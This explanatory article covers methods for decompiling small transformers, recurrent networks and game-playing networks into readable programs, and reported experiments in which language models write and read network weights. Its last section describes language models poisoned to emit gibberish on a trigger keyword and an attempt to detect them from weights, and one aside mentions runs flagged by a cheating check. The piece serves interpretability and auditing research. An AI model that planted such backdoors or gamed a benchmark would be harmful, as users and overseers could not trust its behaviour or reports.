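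The rewriting is exact only if layer normalisation can be simplified without changing the result. Before a head or MLP reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the stream's mean and divides by its spread. The spread depends on all the terms of the sum together, so the terms can't be treated separately. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a fixed, trained constant. They prove that if this changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. In practice they accept small changes, but if there are too many, the decompilation fails at this step.

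### Step two: deleting and simplifying lines

The second step prunes the program with a search like the one Gao and colleagues used on sparse transformers, but this one switches off connections instead of nodes and is designed to preserve the original model's predictions, including its mistakes. A learned constant replaces anything switched off. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the search first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs. It then expands only what remains into separate paths, prunes those, and finally prunes individual selectors.

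An algorithm then tries to replace each remaining matrix with one from a library. The library includes "same token" (k == q), "one position back" (k == q − 1) and "every position equally". MLPs have a library too, with operations such as passing the input through unchanged or keeping only its largest entry. Replacement succeeded for 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. Where it fails, the algorithm tries to reduce the matrices to a few whole numbers. A person then has to interpret these operations from pictures of their matrices or from sample inputs and outputs.

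Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the original model on at least 90% of inputs, and they pick the shortest program that does. This measure of fidelity is strict, because if the model copies a list of 100 numbers and the program differs on one of them, the whole list counts as a mismatch. But the threshold applies to the pruned program, and substituting library operations afterwards can lower the match. For two of the published programs, it fell to 80% and 86%.

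Comparing the program with the model's predictions rather than the right answers helps guard against the problem Drori found, where pruning assembled circuits for rules the model had never learned. It does not rule the problem out, because the search trains constants and replacement MLPs to make the program's outputs match the model's.

### Three recovered programs

One task is to name the most frequent letter in a string. The recovered program has three lines:

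```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean that no selector remains, so every position gets equal weight. Suppose the input is "bacaab" between a start marker and a separator, which makes eight tokens. Then a1 holds 3/8 for a, 2/8 for b and 1/8 each for c and the two markers. The second line uses each letter's share as its score and ignores the markers (the code above omits this detail), so the prediction is "a". Both the 56-line translation and the one with 16 million lines reduce to this program.

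A second task is to copy a list in which no token occurs twice. Leaving out the special handling of markers, the program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

The first two lines label every position with the token before it. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23. The next two lines find the position labelled 23, which holds a 6, and the last line predicts 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and named it an induction head. The tokens must be unique because if 23 occurred twice, two positions would carry the label 23, and a2 would mix the tokens found there.

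The third program checks brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" as the opening bracket and "b" as the closing one. It too averages *token* over all positions, and an MLP then determines which symbols may come next. After "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". There is exactly one start marker, so its share is the share of a single symbol. The shares of "a" and "b" differ by that amount, so one bracket is open. Another may open as long as the difference is less than four times the start marker's share.

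Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also relied on an average, which shrank as the list grew, so the circuit failed on long lists. Here the start marker's share shrinks at the same rate, so the comparison still works. No library operation matched the MLP, so the thresholds come from inspecting its behaviour on sample inputs.

### Which models yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table gives the best model's accuracy on the longest inputs for each of 11 algorithmic tasks.

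| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Method of the recovered program |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent of two bits | 100.0% | compare shares |
| Most frequent letter | 99.7% | compare shares |
| Three bit strings interleaved, majority of each | 97.9% | compare shares over every third position |
| Sort numbers | 100.0% | attend to the smallest number above the current one |
| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | map each number to the next, with attention for start and end |
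| Copy, no repeated tokens | 99.1% | find what followed the current token |
| Copy backwards, no repeated tokens | 99.6% | find what preceded the current token |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 99.7% | match the last two tokens |
| Is the number of 1s even? | 63.2% | none |
| Add binary numbers | 0.0% | none |
| Copy with any repeats | 0.0% | none |

The split is perfect, but it is less impressive for the evenness and addition tasks because the models had not fully learned them. Even at the lengths they trained on, those models were right on only 94% and 50% of inputs, respectively.

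Two models trained on the counting task had the same architecture, one layer with four heads, but different learning rates. Both were perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens. On inputs of over 100 tokens, one was right 94.8% of the time and the other was never right, and only the more accurate model could be decompiled.

The other tasks were 17 *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by a rule, such as properly nested brackets. The model reads a string and has to list the symbols that may come next. Fourteen models generalised to longer strings, and nine of those yielded programs, but none of the three that failed to generalise did.

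Training the same architecture from different random starts often gave the same program. All ten models trained on the most-frequent-letter task gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different graphs. The graphs show which head does the averaging, while the program shows only that some head does.

### Why a failed decompilation says little

Huang and colleagues consider the failures informative because they would not expect models that fail on longer inputs to contain short programs. They also tried pruning with layer normalisation left intact on the models that had failed because of it. Most still needed many connections, which fits the idea that their computations are tangled.

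Decompilation can fail even when a short program for the task exists. In the bracket tasks, it worked for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, although the depth-3 model was perfect on long strings. Lowering the threshold in the depth-4 program by one would give a short program for depth 3. The failure doesn't show whether the trained model computes the answer differently or does nearly the same thing but uses layer normalisation in a way that D-RASP can't express.

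All five models that generalised to longer strings but yielded no program failed at the layer-normalisation step. A closely related version of RASP provably can't express the language of one of these models, which is an independent reason for that failure. The other four failures could be limitations of the method.

Results can also vary between models trained on the same task. All ten models trained to copy lists without repeated pairs generalised, but only seven could be decompiled into programs. None of the ten models trained on the interleaved majorities task reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but two could still be decompiled.

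Whether a program can be extracted also depends on which inputs it must match. Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them only on the short ones. They succeeded for three. Extraction had failed earlier for these three because the programs also had to reproduce the models' erratic behaviour on long inputs. The new programs can't explain why the models fail on long inputs, because they don't match the models there.

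### Programs from recurrent networks

An earlier method, MIPS, extracts Python from recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write such a network as

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where xᵢ is the current item, yᵢ is the output and the hidden state hᵢ is the network's memory, a list of numbers. MIPS searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a standard form, which removes arbitrary choices like the scaling and mixing of units.

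The next step is to find out what the memory stores. In a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. Other networks store whole numbers that have been scaled and shifted. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, and the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. With the memory in bits or whole numbers, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python loop.

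MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 in total. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so for each of the 30 tasks MIPS didn't solve, it failed to extract a correct program from a network that had learned the task perfectly. Some steps also scale badly. For example, MIPS decides which cluster stands for which bits by trying every possible assignment, and there are 24 assignments for two bits but about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

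### A transformer designed for extraction

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the transformer's architecture to make a program easier to extract. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a growing list of separate numbers, so no module can overwrite or blend earlier results. An attention head copies one number from one position, and a small MLP usually reads two numbers and returns one. Each module starts training with a weighted mixture of possible inputs, which narrows until the module reads specific ones.

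After training, a program checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window. A formula-finding tool, PySR, fits an expression to each MLP. One task was exclusive or, applied to the current bit x and the previous bit p. After merging two heads that both fetch p, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

y = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

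Apart from rounding, this hard-to-read expression multiplies out to x + p − 2xp, which is exclusive or when x and p are each 0 or 1.

The Discrete Transformer produced perfect programs for 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and MIPS did so for 21. Most of these tasks came from the MIPS benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues had left out those whose rules don't fit PySR's formulas. They added five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle because it needs discrete states. All sequences had a fixed length of ten, so the scores don't measure how well the programs generalise to longer inputs.

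The architecture also gives researchers some control over the program they get. A model trained to output the larger of the last two numbers normally computed it in an MLP. With the MLPs removed, it learned to copy the larger number through attention.

This design allows a narrower range of computations. A head that copies one number can't average over a whole string, as the first line of the most-frequent-letter program in D-RASP does. Zhang and colleagues had to allow soft attention again for a task that required averages. Their programs also describe models built to be translated into programs, whereas Huang and colleagues' results are evidence about ordinary transformers.

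### From single tasks to language models

The ordinary transformers were still very small, with at most four layers and 256 channels, and each learned a single task with an exact rule. Like GPT-2, they used absolute positions, meaning a separate learned embedding for each position. Most current language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues chose absolute positions because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for them, and they note that many of the recovered programs don't use *pos* at all.

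Named entries would be less helpful with a large vocabulary. A selector between tokens is a matrix with one row and one column per token. The sorting task uses 150 numbers, so its matrix has about 22,500 entries and fits in a picture. With 50,000 tokens, the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Combining variables increases the number of entries further. One of the copying programs has a separate entry for every sequence of three tokens, which is over 4,000 entries for an alphabet of 16.

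Huang and colleagues doubt that any short program could describe a whole language model, because the model has to handle grammar and facts about the world as well as algorithms. They find it more plausible that such a model contains short programs for particular tasks, since induction heads like the one in the copying program occur in real language models. They have not yet tried to extract such a program.

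## A game-playing network read back into Python

The transformers and recurrent networks in those extraction experiments learned their weights by gradient descent. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. It did this in a single reply, without running any code or testing the network. According to the post, the network scored 517, while one with the same layers scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

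Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain then spent three days checking these claims for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They asked Astra for three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. They call their findings preliminary. Most are based on one to five runs, and the same families of language models they were testing wrote much of the code.

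They also doubt that 25 is a fair score for a trained network, because the MIT researchers probably hadn't tuned their training well. Kong, Wu and Zhang (2024) report about 679 for a tuned version of the same training method, PPO, though the two scores may not be directly comparable.

### Six units that predict where the ball lands

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to return a ball, which breaks the bricks above. This miniature version has a board of 10 by 10 cells. The network receives six grids of zeros and ones, most of which mark where one kind of object is, so it has 600 inputs. These feed 32 units, which feed another 32, which feed six outputs, one for each action. With the biases, this makes

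(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486 weights

Astra made only 815 of them nonzero and used only six of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of the six track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

The weights into the second layer are mostly in the hundreds, which makes its units behave like on/off switches. Suppose a unit should be on when the ball will land to the right of the paddle, and it applies the S-shaped function σ from the soft decision tree to

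w × (landing column − paddle column − 0.5)

With w = 1, the unit outputs 0.62 if the ball will land one column to the right and 0.38 if it will land on the paddle. With w = 200, the two outputs are almost exactly 1 and 0, so a reader can replace the arithmetic with an `if` statement.

Astra had not simply memorised a Breakout network. Goworek and colleagues asked it to write networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The networks it wrote for these versions averaged 515, whereas a network it had written for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the same two versions.

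Goworek and colleagues suspected that the language models first devise a strategy that could be written as a program and then translate it into weights. So they asked several models for the same strategy both as a program and as weights.

| Language model | Released | Breakout score of its Python program | Breakout score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
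| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 |

Opus 5 could already write a strong program but not a strong network, so the new ability seems to be translating a program into weights. Opus 5.5's network average includes two runs scored as 0 because it ran out of output before writing any weights. Its one finished network scored 336. Every model's program did better than its network, so writing weights is not yet a good way to get a Breakout player.

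### The decompilation test

If the network is a translated program, it should be possible to translate it back. Goworek and colleagues separately gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the network's weights, a description of its inputs and outputs, and the game's rules and source code. Both could analyse the weights with Python, but they were told not to run the network or any layer of it, and not to simulate the game. Nothing enforced these limits, though another AI agent later checked that they had complied. Astra took about four minutes and Opus 5.5 about six.

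Both Python programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. In outline, they amount to this:

```
landing = column where the ball will come down, after any bounces
if landing is left of the paddle, move left
if landing is right of the paddle, move right
otherwise stay
```

Neither model found any connection from the bricks to the rest of the network: the weights are all zero. The network can still score about 500, presumably because a ball that stays in play keeps hitting bricks. It would be hard to establish from watching games that the network ignores the bricks, since a player who aimed at them would also spend most of the time under the ball.

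The models had the rules of Breakout, but they seem to have read the network closely rather than just written down a sensible strategy. They decompiled much worse networks too, including one by GPT-5.6 Sol that scored 14 and one by Opus 4.5 that scored 1, and their programs reproduced the mistakes in every state tested. They also decompiled Astra's network when they knew nothing about the game. They worked out that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

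Matching outputs can't show that a program follows the network's steps. But the two models also described the same six units in the same way, and their description matched the design Astra wrote down before setting the weights, which is evidence that the program does follow those steps.

The Breakout network consists of matrices like any other neural network, but it is readable because Astra gave each unit one job and left most connections out, and because every input is a named cell on a board. It is a counterexample to an old objection, described in *Reading Made-Up Minds*, that neural networks store knowledge as numbers with no visible meaning, which makes programming them by hand seem unthinkable.

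Ordinary training keeps the named inputs but does none of the rest. A PPO-trained network of this kind has almost no zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08, compared with 10 for the weights that Astra set. Goworek and colleagues don't report decompiling such a network. Their result shows that a network compiled from a program can be turned back into one, which is a much weaker claim than saying that trained networks contain readable programs. For trained networks, the programs recovered from small transformers are better evidence.

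### What a heatmap shows about trained networks

The MIT researchers had also shown Astra the raw weights of trained networks and asked which game each one played. Goworek and colleagues repeated this with networks for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra and Opus 5.5 were each right 12 times out of 12. When the experimenters shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the answers must have depended on how the weights were arranged.

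A person can see much of the same information in a picture. Sean Goedecke pointed out in a blog post that a few lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap. For each input j, one computes the overall size of the weights that leave it,

√(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ²)

and colours the matching cell of the board. The grid for the player's own position then shows a row for Breakout's paddle, a column for Pong's and the corridors of a maze for Pac-Man. This happens because gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If an object never appears in some cell, that input is always 0, and its weights keep their small starting values. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training.

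To find out whether Astra could read more than this, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, in which the "do nothing" action hits a mole | nine holes in a 3-by-3 grid, some of them dangerous | how to hit a mole |
| An asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets | a moving target on the bottom row, hazards on the way, and an "up" action with no effect | that the ship fires the hazards |
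| A shooter on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots | a player who stays on one row | in two of three runs, that "up" and "down" fire; in all three, that missed shots wrap around the screen |

Astra was reading these particular networks rather than guessing a typical layout. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained more briefly, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. In one run it also went beyond the heatmap, reasoning that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the shooter, since their weights were strong but the player never left its row. Mostly, though, it identified where things were but not how the game worked, and guessed the rest from familiar games. It called the asteroid game Frogger all three times.

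*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, which take pixels as input and have about 125,000 weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights but no tools. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that the output weights split the ten classes into vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Opus 5.5 found the same split at the new positions but still assumed the standard order of class names, so it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For instance, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse.

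Opus 5.5 also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs. It noticed a feature that responded to green and favoured one output, and it named that output "frog" when the correct name was "trees". It had traced a few steps correctly but grounded them in the wrong dataset. Ahmed tested most conditions only once and did not test Astra, and he doesn't claim to refute the MIT results.

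### Handwritten digits

A few rules are enough to play Breakout, but nobody has a short program for recognising handwriting. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier with two layers of 32 units, again in one reply and without tools. The classifier's first layer detected strokes, loops and ink in certain regions, and the second compared the results with several imagined versions of each digit.

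| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 10% |
| Networks written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same shape, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks recognised at least 74% of the 0s and 1s but at most 23% of the 9s. The comparison with the averaging method is somewhat uneven, because that method used the training set and Astra saw no images. Still, Astra's 49.6% is well above chance, and it did about as well on digits rotated by a quarter turn, so it can apparently turn a vague idea of what digits look like into weights that partly work. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) explains the gap between the two kinds of task by describing the writing of a game network as compiling a given specification, which learning from examples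 lacks.

Nobody seems to have tried to decompile the digit networks. It might well be possible, since Astra wrote them to a plan, but the resulting program would be readable and wrong half the time.

### Claims about language models

In the MIT post's most widely reported result, Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* that the edit mainly stopped the model from getting stuck in loops before it finished an answer. They ran the same kind of search three times and got gains of 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. Curtis Pyke, another critic, adds that the original gain shrinks sharply if the model picks its words with different settings.

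Matthew Honnibal objected to the phrase "natively read" in the post's title. He pointed out that only three of its experiments used raw weights alone, while all the language-model experiments also allowed Python, and the Qwen edit let Astra run the model. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought the work showed that Astra was surprisingly good at conventional interpretability research, but nothing stranger. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University says the abilities probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments by people.

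A broader test gives a similar picture. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, scored language models from 0 to 1 on 42 tasks. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 at writing networks from nothing but 0.40 at repairing faulty ones, most of them language models. At telling an impossible edit from a merely difficult one, it did about as well as guessing. (The scores are lower bounds, because any run that set off an automatic check for cheating counts as 0 until someone reviews it.)

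The MIT researchers had suggested that models like Astra could one day audit other models without running them. Goworek and colleagues tried this with pairs of small language models. In each pair, they had trained one model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared in its input. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run any code. It picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoned data had been present throughout training. When they had added that data in a short extra round of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck.

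It never found the keyword or described the behaviour, even when it picked the right model. In the 10 successful runs, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in one model and untouched ones in the other, and mistook those tokens for the trigger. The difference probably came from the gibberish, which Goworek and colleagues had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.
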